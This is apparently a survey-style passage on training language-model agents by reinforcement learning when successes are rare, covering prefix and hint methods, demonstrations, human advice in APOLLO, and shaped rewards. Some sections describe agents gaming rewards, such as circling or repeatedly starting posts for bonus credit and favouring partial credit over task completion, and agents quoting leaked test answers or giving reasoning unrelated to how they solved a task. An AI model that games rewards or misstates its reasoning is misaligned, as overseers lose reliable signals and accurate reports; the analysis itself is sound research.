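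Ordinary rejection sampling would give the model one trajectory per problem to imitate. PrefixRL uses that trajectory to generate many new attempts with mixed results, so the model learns much more from it. But finding the trajectory can still be expensive. At $10.79 per attempt, the average in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 512 failed attempts at one task would cost about $5,500. The solutions can come from a different model. When Setlur and colleagues took them from the smaller model, the larger one learned about equally well.

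Training only on problems that came with the opening of a solution also improved performance on the same problems without it, an effect the researchers call *back-generalisation*. Accuracy rose first with openings of about the length used in training, then with shorter ones, and finally with none. When all the training openings were very long, this took much longer, but there was some gain after 800 steps.

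The model did not simply copy the strategy in the opening. On one problem, nearly 90% of its attempts with an opening initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem. That share fell during training, while an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in less than 2% of attempts, became more common. The same shift appeared in attempts without an opening. Setlur and colleagues conclude that training changes internal representations that both kinds of attempt share, and that reaching a familiar intermediate state cannot be the whole explanation. Their evidence is keyword counts for two problems, which casts doubt on POPE's account but does not refute it.

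They also prove that adding these easier versions does not change which policy is best at the original problems, as long as the openings come from correct solutions that some policy of the kind being trained could produce reliably. In the worst case, the number of attempts ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. PrefixRL avoids this by learning the last steps first.

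### Agent-RLVR

Both methods work on mathematics, where the opening of a solution is just text. *Agent-G²* (2026), which supplies openings to agents, notes that earlier methods of this kind had hardly been tested outside mathematics. An agent's first 30 steps also change files, databases or web pages, so the developer has to recreate those changes before the agent can continue.

Written advice avoids that problem, because the agent can start again from the beginning. Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agent-RLVR* with 817 software environments. The agent, a model with 72 billion parameters, first attempted each repair alone. When it failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to the correct patch, wrote a short plan, an explanation of the error and the location of the code to change. The agent then tried again with this advice. The researchers paired each success with an unguided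 failure at the same task and trained the agent on these pairs using direct preference optimisation.

The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. Without the guided attempts, the same procedure gave 19.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on guidance. With 32 attempts per issue, the agent trained with guidance solved 38.4% of issues, compared with 34.2% for the agent trained without it.

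The 2.6-point difference at the first attempt is 13 issues out of 500. Da and colleagues report a larger standard deviation, 3.6 points, for the guided agent. They may have mislabelled a 95% margin of error, which would be about that size for 500 issues, but chance could still explain the difference.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long tasks or very rare successes. The agent software had only two stages, finding the relevant code and editing it. Some of the training trajectories came from Claude, so the agent did not learn only from its own attempts. The advice helped surprisingly little during training, raising the average number of successful attempts per pass through the 817 tasks from 138 (16.9%) to 165 (20.3%).

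### Tests of partial solutions on agents

Two experiments in 2026 applied reverse curricula to language-model agents in simulated households and shops. *CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) restarted the agent from late points in successful trajectories it had found by chance, and did better than GRPO on full attempts.

Du and colleagues used one known solution for each training task. Their agent started near the end of that solution, and whenever it succeeded reliably enough from its current starting point, they moved that point three steps earlier. In the shop, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, though they took the GRPO figure from an earlier paper.

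Late in this training, all eight short action sequences led to the same situation in 46% of the groups, so the agent was exploring very little beyond the known solutions. A second stage, in which the agent started from the beginning and followed its own choices, raised success to 74.7%. Calculating separate advantages for reaching a promising state and for finishing from it raised success to 80.2%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs known solutions and an environment that can restart from intermediate points.

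The most relevant test for rare successes is SPLICE, from the same study in which Hou and colleagues trained a software agent on tasks it almost never solved. When all eight attempts at a task fail, SPLICE picks one at random. A stronger model with 122 billion parameters reads it, chooses a point to intervene and writes three short alternative continuations. The agent then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. If any of these attempts succeeds, the agent trains to imitate the inserted steps, with more weight on those that led to success more often.

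In the Dask example, the first inserted segment never led to a success, the second did once in three attempts, and the third did every time. The method discarded the first segment and gave the second a weight of 0.12 and the third a weight of 0.88.

On the 1,771 hardest training tasks, the agent's success rate reached 15.4% with SPLICE and 6.4% with GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 25.7% with SPLICE and 15.9% with GRPO. The gain was smaller for a newer model that already solved 53.2% of the benchmark. That model scored 61.2% with SPLICE and 58.4% with GRPO. Fine-tuning the smaller agent on the stronger model's complete solutions and then using GRPO gave 24.4%, only slightly below SPLICE's 25.7%.

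More help did not always produce a better agent:

| Maximum length of inserted segment, as a share of an average attempt | Interventions that led to a success | SWE-bench Verified after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The last two scores differ by 1.4 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation across runs with the longest segments (1.3 points), so chance may explain the drop. Still, the longest segments required 68% more work from the stronger model than the 30% segments and did not raise the score.

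Unlike POPE, SPLICE trains the agent to imitate the help it receives. If the stronger model knew the undocumented setting, the inserted steps would include it, and the agent would learn to choose it. POPE would give the setting only in the prompt and rely on the agent to find it later. Qu and colleagues themselves suggest that problems requiring knowledge the model lacks may need solutions as training targets.

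### Dependence on hints

For any hint that leaves every successful trajectory possible, the link between aided and unaided success is

unaided success rate = hinted success rate × average of [π(τ | task) / π(τ | task, hint)] over hinted successes

Here τ is a successful trajectory, and the fraction compares its probability without the hint to its probability with it. For the undocumented setting, the agent is a hundred times less likely to produce each success without the hint, so a success rate of 37% with the hint becomes 0.37% without it. A hint can therefore produce a good training signal for a behaviour that the agent will almost never show without the hint.

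*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this into account by training a second model to write the hints. This model receives a failed attempt and a reference solution. Its reward depends on whether a hint produces a useful mix of successes and failures, and on whether the successes are likely to carry over.

Giving hints less often also seems to make models less dependent on them. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that always trained with hints scored 33.6 on a mathematics test taken without hints. A model that received hints only after failing, and then learned to give the resulting answers to the original prompt, scored 38.4. When the test included misleading hints, the scores were 20.4 and 25.5. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from gradually withdrawing hints on reasoning problems, where the average score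 was 62.6, compared with 60.8 for fixed hints.

A model trained with hints may learn something narrower than one trained without them, even if it performs well on its training problems once the hints are removed. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared models that had learned the training problems equally well. A model given hints that named the key algorithmic idea reached that point in 60 steps instead of 170. On close variants of the problems, it did about as well as the model trained without hints, but it did worse on more distant ones.

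### Leaked answers and guidance that no longer fits

For a software agent, a hint based on test results can reveal part of the answer. According to *SPROUT* (2026), agents that receive such hints often quote test names or expected values. If the developer removes the hint before training, these quotes remain in the agent's output, and the agent learns to act on information it will not have. Da and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned on successful attempts. Including attempts made with guidance lowered the score from 20.8% to 16.8%, which they attribute to overfitting to the guidance prompt.

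*SPROUT* replaces the hint with a first turn that reads as the agent's own, with brief reasoning and real tool calls. This turn stays in the training data, so the later steps make sense without an outside message. Da and colleagues instead told the agent to explain its reasoning as if it had not seen the hint. That may stop the agent from quoting the hint, but its stated reasoning may then have little to do with how it found the repair.

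A correct solution can also be a poor guide once the agent has departed from it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns*, studied a method in which a copy of the model sees a reference solution and scores each action the agent took. Suppose the solution is to buy product A, but the agent has opened product B and sensibly goes back to the search page. The copy may penalise that step because it is not in the solution.

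They measured this on 400 household actions of each kind, all from successful attempts. When the copy was given the reference, it rated useful actions higher if they matched the reference and lower if the agent had already departed from it. Using the reference only when it fitted the agent's situation, and giving the copy information about the agent's progress, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 76.6% to 88.3%. The same change made almost no difference in the simulated shop.

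### Tasks without a known solution

A software project's history usually contains the patch that fixed an old bug, and a hint can be written from that patch. Many specialised tasks have no recorded solution. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses records of actions, which are easier to obtain than complete solutions but still exist only where someone has already worked on such tasks.

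Otherwise, the guidance has to come from the agent's own failures. In *MobileForge* (2026), a phone agent had to save an audio recording under a particular name, but it added the name to text already in the field. A critic model advised it to clear the field first, and the next attempt succeeded. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026), the agent tries to identify the turn at which it went wrong and restarts from there, so it doesn't have to repeat the correct steps. If it picks the wrong turn, the retry is less likely to help.

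Both methods need failures that give some evidence of their cause. The phone agent's mistake was visible in the text field on the screen. But a training run that fails because of an undocumented setting may produce only a poor result, and neither the agent nor a critic could tell from that which setting to change.

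## Demonstrations and live human guidance

Someone who already knows the right setting can do the task, and the agent can learn from a record of it. Training on these successful examples before reinforcement learning begins gives the agent a *warm start*, so it no longer has to discover the right action by chance.

A language model gives each option a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a demonstration raises the chosen option's score in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the option's current probability, so the increase is largest for actions the agent rarely takes. If the agent picks the undocumented setting 1% of the time, each demonstration raises that setting's score by 99% of the maximum amount. With outcome rewards alone, the agent would need about 270 attempts on average to find one success.

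In the TravelPlanner experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the DeepSeek model's successful trajectories and then used GRPO. These are the success rates with a pure outcome reward:

| Model size | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% |

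After imitation alone, even the largest model failed four times in five, but imitation made outcome rewards usable. At the success rates in the middle column, up to 44%, 65% and 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with less than 1% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. All the reinforcement-learning runs began from the fine-tuned models, so the experiment does not show how well the untrained ones would have learned. The two smaller untrained models had no successes to start from, so they would probably have learned nothing for a long time.

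A model that already succeeds fairly often may not need a warm start. CANOPY's agent learned without one. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes training a model for business use from one that had already been through reinforcement learning and scored 54.1% on a test of tool use over several turns. Imitation lowered the score to 53.3%, while further reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%.

Combining the two methods does not always help either. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared imitation, GRPO, and imitation followed by GRPO on six models. Imitation that adjusted only a small set of added parameters did best in 15 of 18 settings where the test resembled the training data. When the test came from a different dataset, GRPO won slightly more often, but it beat imitation by less than one point on average. The combination was rarely the best on either kind of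 test.

### When imitation narrows the policy

A demonstration shows one way to do a task, and imitating it makes every other way less likely. *PACT* (2026) warns that this can constrain an agent too much when several sequences of tool calls would work. Suppose an agent uses two approaches equally often, and then imitation training on demonstrations of one makes it choose that one 99.8% of the time. On a task that only the other approach can solve, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, the agent's success rate falls from 5% to 0.02%. The share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success falls from 34% to about 0.2%.

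Qu and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing on hard mathematics problems. After a warm start, their model's entropy collapsed and stayed low throughout reinforcement learning, and fewer problems became solvable than with POPE. This happened even when the warm-start examples paired a short opening from a human solution with the model's own correct continuation. Most attempts then began nearly the same way, so the model had little variety to learn from.

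Wu and colleagues kept their warm start small to leave room for exploration. Another option is to change how the model imitates. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the model's own predictions, with their randomness adjusted token by token, as a second training target. This preserved more variety than ordinary imitation and led to better results after reinforcement learning. However, the method may help less when the model knows little about the subject, as is often true of specialised tasks.

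### Demonstrations from tiny networks

Small neural networks can provide demonstrations in place of a person or a larger language model. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train networks of only about 10,000 parameters on games and puzzles. These networks can play far more rounds than a language model could. A program turns their games into text, and the language model learns to imitate them before training further with reinforcement learning.

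These are the scores of a language model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Average over six games | Sudoku on a 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Imitation only | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The Sudoku results also show how much the starting success rate matters. A 7-billion-parameter model that solved 8% of the puzzles before training reached 74% through reinforcement learning alone. The 3-billion-parameter model started at zero and reached only 6%.

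The demonstrations did not have to be very good. Wang, Ma and colleagues also stopped training the small networks after a tenth of the usual time, when the networks solved 55% of the Sudoku puzzles and 34% of the hardest Rubik's Cube puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the language model that imitated them still reached 98% on Sudoku and 60% on the cube, where better demonstrations had led to 90%.

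SCOUT also reduced the compute needed for training on the cube from 24 GPU-hours to 9.6. Much of the reduction came from shorter outputs, because the demonstrations contained no written reasoning. The method suits games with a few possible moves and a position that fits in a small grid. A network of this size could not explore a software project or run a machine-learning experiment, so demonstrations for such tasks have to come from elsewhere.

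### Seventy-eight trajectories made with human help

For *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research requests, repeating each request until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens and included the students' feedback and the agent's recoveries from mistakes.

Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, on these trajectories raised its AgencyBench score from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training it on 10,000 trajectories from an existing coding dataset raised the score to only 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

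That conclusion rests mainly on ten test tasks. The paper's example of a user request, a Gomoku board game built in five stages, closely matches one of them. If that request was also in the training set, part of the gain came from practising a test task. The average of seven other coding and tool-use scores rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the command-line tools, and by about one point without them. The experiment also had no version in which GPT-5 worked alone, so it cannot separate the students' contribution from GPT-5's.

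### How APOLLO collects advice

Fu and colleagues did make such a comparison for APOLLO, the system they proposed to address the collapse of outcome-driven sampling. They tested it on the 20 tasks of *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which come from 14 papers on language models. The benchmark's designers removed each paper's main new idea from its code, so the agent has to devise its own method. In one task, it has to stop a model's entropy from collapsing during reinforcement learning.

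The agent can submit up to four times and sees its score after each submission. A simple baseline scores about 0 and the original paper's method about 80. Agents took between 2 and 36 hours to reach their best scores. Wu, Fu and colleagues found that the agents were often impatient and managed computing resources badly.

For training, Fu and colleagues created 18 other tasks, such as finding data to teach a model to translate Moroccan Arabic. Most allowed the agent eight GPUs for between 5 and 48 hours. They collected and used the trajectories as follows:

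1. Claude Sonnet 4 works on a task by itself. When its history grows too long, it summarises the older half.
2. One of two human annotators looks in from time to time through a page that shows the agent's actions, terminals and file changes. They might check every ten minutes while the agent writes a training script, every six hours while the script runs, and not at all while they sleep.
3. If the agent is going wrong, the annotator types advice. The system holds the message until the agent has finished its current action, then adds it to the environment's response.
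4. Afterwards, a program masks actions that produced error messages. A language model masks other bad actions, including ones that conflict with the advice.
5. GLM-4.5 trains to imitate the remaining actions and the summaries.

This arrangement let one person guide a run for more than 30 hours. The advice could supply facts that sampling is unlikely to find, such as that a particular vision model needs the `qwen2_vl` template in the training software. But the annotators were asked to prefer giving advice that would carry over to other tasks, such as how to work out a data format from the documentation, over writing the file themselves.

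The masking instructions also contain a good deal of expertise. They tell the language model to reject edits to files the agent has not just inspected, training runs that leave GPUs idle, and slow software libraries when faster ones are available. They also tell it to keep long waits during training, because these show patience.

### What the scores support

The trained agents worked on the test tasks without human help. These are their average scores, based on each agent's last submission:

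| Model | Final score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, untrained | 11.85 |
| Trained without human interaction | 12.66 |
| Trained with interaction but without masking | 18.46 |
| Trained with both (APOLLO) | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison | 24.01 |

Imitating Claude's unguided work barely helped, although Claude scored twice as high as the untrained model. Adding human advice made a large difference. The APOLLO model kept improving for about 16 hours, while the untrained model stopped improving after about four. In one task, the untrained model checked its training run every 30 or 60 seconds and ended it while the software was still loading, whereas the APOLLO model waited for its run to finish.

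The abstract reports an improvement of more than 50% over the untrained model and 28% over the version without human interaction. The improvements calculated from the final scores are 84% and 73%, and those calculated from each agent's best submission are 80% and 85%. The 28% figure matches neither set of scores.

Almost half of APOLLO's lead over the model trained without interaction came from the five data-augmentation tasks. On these tasks, the untrained model averaged 25.49, the model trained without interaction 6.87 and the APOLLO model 23.27. Human advice therefore only prevented damage here that imitation would otherwise have done.

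The evidence for masking is weaker. Nearly all of its advantage comes from three loss-design tasks, and the APOLLO model scored points on only one of them. On the other 17 tasks, the average score was 21.9 with masking and 21.4 without. The version without interaction averaged 13.5 on the same 17 tasks, so the benefit of human advice does not depend on that one loss-design task.

Fu and colleagues give a single score for each model and no margins of error. With 20 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the averages noticeably. Ten of the 18 training tasks draw on the same papers as test tasks. The tasks differ, but some of the advice may have been unusually relevant to the test.

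The gain from human advice, even if real, is little evidence about whether outcome-driven sampling collapses. Fu and colleagues describe the version without interaction as a type of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it trained GLM-4.5 to imitate Claude's work with bad actions masked, so GLM-4.5 never learned from the outcomes of its own attempts. A weak result from imitating Claude's flawed research is a different failure from having no successes to learn from. A direct test would run GRPO or ordinary rejection sampling on the 18 training tasks, set a score that counts as success, and report how many attempts reached it.

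The one source they cite for the claim does not fill this gap. In *Hybrid Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Sane (2025) proposes sampling several actions at each step while keeping PPO's critic. Sane says this method learns more efficiently than PPO, especially when rewards are sparse. He tested it in his own synthetic simulation, which he describes as a basic check of an early version. The test used no language-model agents and did not measure how often agents succeed on specialised tasks.

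### What expert advice costs

Fu and colleagues do not report the total time their annotators spent, but their examples allow a rough estimate. An expert who checked a 30-hour run every ten minutes for the first three hours and every six hours after that would make 22 checks. At five minutes each, the checks would take a little under two hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $180, compared with $3,000 for watching the whole run.

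Whether this is worth paying depends on the price of an attempt. If an attempt costs c, advice adds h, and advice raises the success rate from p to p′, then advice lowers the cost per success when

p′ / p > 1 + h / c

If eight GPUs cost $20 an hour, the 30-hour run costs $600, and advice pays for itself if it raises the success rate by about a third. Attempts in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cost only $10.79 and took about 90 minutes. Checking such an attempt every ten minutes would cost about $75, so advice would have to raise the success rate eightfold to pay for itself. That might be possible if the success rate without advice is 0.1%, but if it is 6.4%, advice would have to raise it to more than half. Expert advice therefore makes most sense when attempts are expensive or almost never succeed.

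The calculation assumes that suitable experts are available. Two annotators could cover 18 tasks in their own field, language-model research. A developer training one agent for accounting, chemistry and aircraft maintenance would need different advisers for each field.

### Whether a stronger model could give the advice

Models can already do part of this work. In SPLICE, a stronger model intervened briefly to help a software agent learn from tasks on which every attempt had failed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fully automated system that produced 1,535 command-line environments and 2,852 long trajectories, about 37 times as many as the students made with GPT-5. Fu and colleagues expect human guidance to remain useful only until AI systems are better than the best human professionals at spotting problems and giving advice.

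Correcting several of the mistakes that APOLLO's annotators and masking rules dealt with, such as choosing a slow library or stopping a run too early, requires general technical knowledge. A newer model that has this knowledge could probably correct them in an older one. To test this, a developer could repeat the APOLLO experiment with a stronger model in place of the two annotators, and also train on the stronger model's own attempts. If using those attempts as demonstrations worked as well as having the stronger model give live advice, the advice would be unnecessary.

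People are more likely than the model itself to give it useful advice. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which tests agents on simulated workplace tasks, human-written hints raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. Several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. The hints helped the model during the test but did not train it. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the gap may be smaller today.

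The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to provide guidance. Some facts are also missing from every model's training data, such as how a particular company defines a lost customer. If the company has not written its definition down, the agent needs guidance from someone who works there.

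## Rewarding partial progress

A developer who has neither an expert nor a stronger model to give advice can still change how the verifier scores failures. If failed attempts receive different rewards, a group without any success produces a gradient. A *shaped reward* does this by adding credit for intermediate progress to the outcome reward. The credit can take several forms:

- *Partial credit from the grader* is the share of tests or requirements that the final result meets.
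- *Subgoal rewards* go to the agent during an attempt, whenever it completes a milestone such as reproducing a bug.
- *Step values* estimate how much each step changed the chance of success. A trained model can supply them, or the developer can run further attempts from the points before and after a step.

Failed attempts at long tasks often differ in how much of the task they complete. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues divided each task into subtasks, scored each subtask from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. Of the 782 runs, 30.8% scored less than 0.05, and 62.8% scored more than that without passing. Kimi K2.6 passed none of the 46 tasks but averaged 0.25, so partial credit could have separated its better failures from its worse ones. Li and colleagues used these scores only to compare models, not to train them.

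### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can change which policy is best. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, earning the reward on part of every lap.

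Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher when the agent is closer to finishing. (The state is everything that affects what can happen next, such as the contents of the files.) A step from state s to state s′ then earns

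F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A step that brings the agent closer to finishing usually increases its total reward, and a step backwards reduces it.

Over an attempt that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

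The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the developer sets the potential to zero once an attempt has ended, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which is the same for every attempt at the task, whatever the agent does. The shaping changes the average total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the developer can assume more about the environment.

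A web task provides an example. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, divide the task of asking a sports forum to recommend running shoes under $100 into four subgoals: open the forum, start a new post, write the question and submit it. Suppose the potential is 0.25 times the number of subgoals currently completed, γ is 1, and success earns an outcome reward of 1. The table compares this with a simple bonus of 0.25 each time the agent completes a subgoal:

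| Attempt | Outcome reward only | With a simple bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the right question | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Starts a post, then gives up | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starts and discards a post seven times, then gives up | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The simple bonus gives the agent as much reward for repeatedly starting a post as for finishing the task. Potential-based shaping subtracts 0.25 each time the agent discards the post, and removes the rest of its credit when it gives up.

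### Why GRPO gains nothing from the safe version

The cancellation that leaves the best policy unchanged also prevents potential-based shaping from giving GRPO a training signal. GRPO gives each attempt a single score, and the shaping changes every score in a group by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). The group's mean changes by that amount too, so when every attempt fails, the advantages are still zero.

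Potential-based shaping can help a method that uses a critic to learn from individual steps. If the critic at first predicts zero everywhere, a step that completes a subgoal immediately gets an advantage of +0.25. If the agent keeps failing, the critic learns to predict the later loss of that credit, and the advantage fades. Wang and colleagues include a proof, adapted from earlier work, that this shaping is equivalent, in a standard method of learning action values, to starting the estimates at Φ instead of zero. The agent then starts with a guess about which states are promising, which experience can correct.

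A developer can get a gradient from failed groups in GRPO by keeping the potential of the last state, Φ(s_T), instead of setting it to zero. Each attempt's score then includes partial credit for how far the agent got, but the shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Partial credit can do harm even when its weight is small. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail and two of them earn half credit. At full weight those two score 0.5, and at a weight of 0.01 they score 0.005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so they get an advantage of +1.73 either way, as much as if they had been the group's only two successes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for groups in which every attempt fails and the shaped reward accounts for nearly all the variation. It also reports that rewards for an agent's own predictions made GRPO training collapse. A small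 weight still helps in a group that contains a success, because the success then far outscores the best failure. With Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, a small weight also keeps the effect small when every attempt fails.

### When an incomplete result pays better

Partial credit can reward a reliable but incomplete result more than a risky attempt at the whole task. Suppose one approach always meets 80% of the requirements but can never meet them all. Another meets them all in 30% of attempts and meets 20% of the requirements in the rest. The first earns 0.80 in partial credit, and the second earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average. An outcome reward would be higher on average for the second approach, because the first never succeeds.

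A bonus for complete success can correct this, but the rarer success is, the larger the bonus must be. In this example, it must exceed 1.2. If the risky approach succeeded in only 1% of attempts, it would have to exceed 59. The bonus therefore has to be largest on the tasks where an outcome reward gives the least signal.

Another remedy is to use partial credit only temporarily. *RSPO* (2026) uses rewards for intermediate progress to guide exploration, but trains the final policy on outcome rewards, including on attempts the agent made while following the intermediate rewards. If some of those attempts succeed, the agent can learn from them without the partial credit affecting its final objective.

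### Step values without any successes

Step values estimated from outcomes alone can replace hand-designed partial credit only if the agent sometimes succeeds. To estimate them, the developer restarts the agent several times from a state s and takes the share of these continuations that succeed as the value V(s). A step from s to s′ is then worth V(s′) − V(s). If no continuation succeeds from either state, both values are zero, so the step is worth zero too. This is why VinePPO learned nothing in the star-graph experiment.

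Continuations may have a realistic chance of success only if they start near the end of the task. The earlier agent, with a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, succeeds from the start about once in a million attempts. With five steps left, it succeeds about 3% of the time, and there is a 27% chance that at least one of ten continuations succeeds. But the agent reaches that point without a mistake only once in about 33,000 attempts. If it has already made a fatal mistake, every continuation fails.

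A model trained to predict outcomes has a similar limitation. In the web-agent study, one critic learns to predict final success, and every step of a failed attempt gets the label 0, even if the agent completed three of the four subgoals. Methods that derive signals for individual steps from outcomes also depend on successes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several, including GiGPO and SPA-RL, which divides the final reward among the steps.

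Partial credit and subgoal rewards can work without successes because they use extra information: someone has specified what progress looks like.

### Four rewards for travel planning

Wu and colleagues compared four reward designs on TravelPlanner:

- The *outcome* reward gives one point for a successful plan and nothing otherwise.
- The *group* reward gives a point for meeting all the commonsense rules, a point for meeting all the traveller's demands, and a point for success.
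- The *dense* reward also adds the share of checks passed in each of the two groups.
- The *staged* reward starts as the dense reward and changes to the outcome reward during training.

These are the success rates on 1,000 test tasks:

| Model size | Outcome | Group | Dense | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.8% | 30.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 46.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
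| 7 billion | 60.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The outcome reward did not score highest at any of the three model sizes, and Wu and colleagues conclude that outcomes alone are insufficient for long tasks. The results support this only weakly. The outcome reward came second for the smallest and largest models, and it trailed the best design by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and differences between training runs add to that. If all four designs were equally good, the outcome reward would still have a 42% chance of not coming first at any of the three sizes.

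All the runs also began from a warm start. Starting from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model would have been a harder test for the outcome reward, because that model almost never succeeded. It did pass more than half of the commonsense checks, which partial credit could have rewarded.

The largest model's results also suggest that partial credit can shift effort to the easier requirements. With the group reward, its plans met all the commonsense rules 89.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% with the outcome reward. But they met all the traveller's demands less often (60.0% compared with 64.0%), and the success rate was slightly lower.

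The choice of reward also affected the agents' performance outside travel planning. Wu and colleagues tested them on seven sets of questions answerable by searching Wikipedia. After the warm start, the largest model averaged 41.9%. Training with the dense reward lowered this to 36.7%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the travel task, while the group reward raised it to 42.9%. But the outcome reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%, so reward density cannot be the whole explanation. For the smallest model, the dense reward raised the average from 11.5% to 24.3%, a larger gain than the outcome reward produced.

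### Comparisons on other tasks

CANOPY tests partial credit without a warm start. When Pu and colleagues rewarded their AppWorld agent for the share of tests passed instead of only for passing them all, its success rate fell from 79.5% to 77.7%. They argue that partial credit mainly makes up for too few attempts, and that it can push a policy towards passing individual tests instead of completing the task.

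The experiment supports only part of that argument. With groups of 32, almost every group soon contained a success, so partial credit had little left to fix. The experiment did not test partial credit with groups of eight, where it should help more if the paper's explanation is right. The difference of 1.8 points could also easily be chance, since each version had only one training run.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the effect depends on the training algorithm. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a text-based game, TextWorld, with rewards at different intervals:

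| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (only on completion) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Before training, the model scored 0.29. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, did better with either kind of more frequent reward. PPO did best with the most frequent rewards but made no progress with the intermediate ones. More frequent rewards are therefore not always better, even in a simple game.

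Other differences between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the reward. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent trained on outcomes scored 68% and one trained with denser rewards scored 54%. The analysis attributes 70% of this gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the first run, and another 25% to the denser reward, which directed about a quarter of the update to steps, such as reading information, that did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

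### Grading office work by criteria

Researchers have also used partial credit to train models on much harder tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and other software. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. For each task, a program checked the final files against a list of criteria, and the basic reward was the share of criteria met.

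The untrained model rarely solved these tasks in four attempts, so Mehta and colleagues considered pass-or-fail rewards too sparse to start with. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 trajectories that had scored above 0.9, all from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. During reinforcement learning, they also set a minimum reward for attempts that met fewer than half the criteria. This minimum was the sum of 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools, so it was at most 0.40. If the share of criteria met was higher than this minimum, the agent received that share instead.

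In a test with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks had a complete success, but 82.7% had at least one attempt with a reward above zero. The second figure overstates the training signal, because a single tool call was enough for a reward of 0.05, and GRPO-style training needs rewards that differ between attempts at the same task. The minimum reward can also remove useful differences. An attempt that met 10% of the criteria and one that met 35% would both receive 0.40 if, in each, the agent had made six calls with enough different tools and finished normally.

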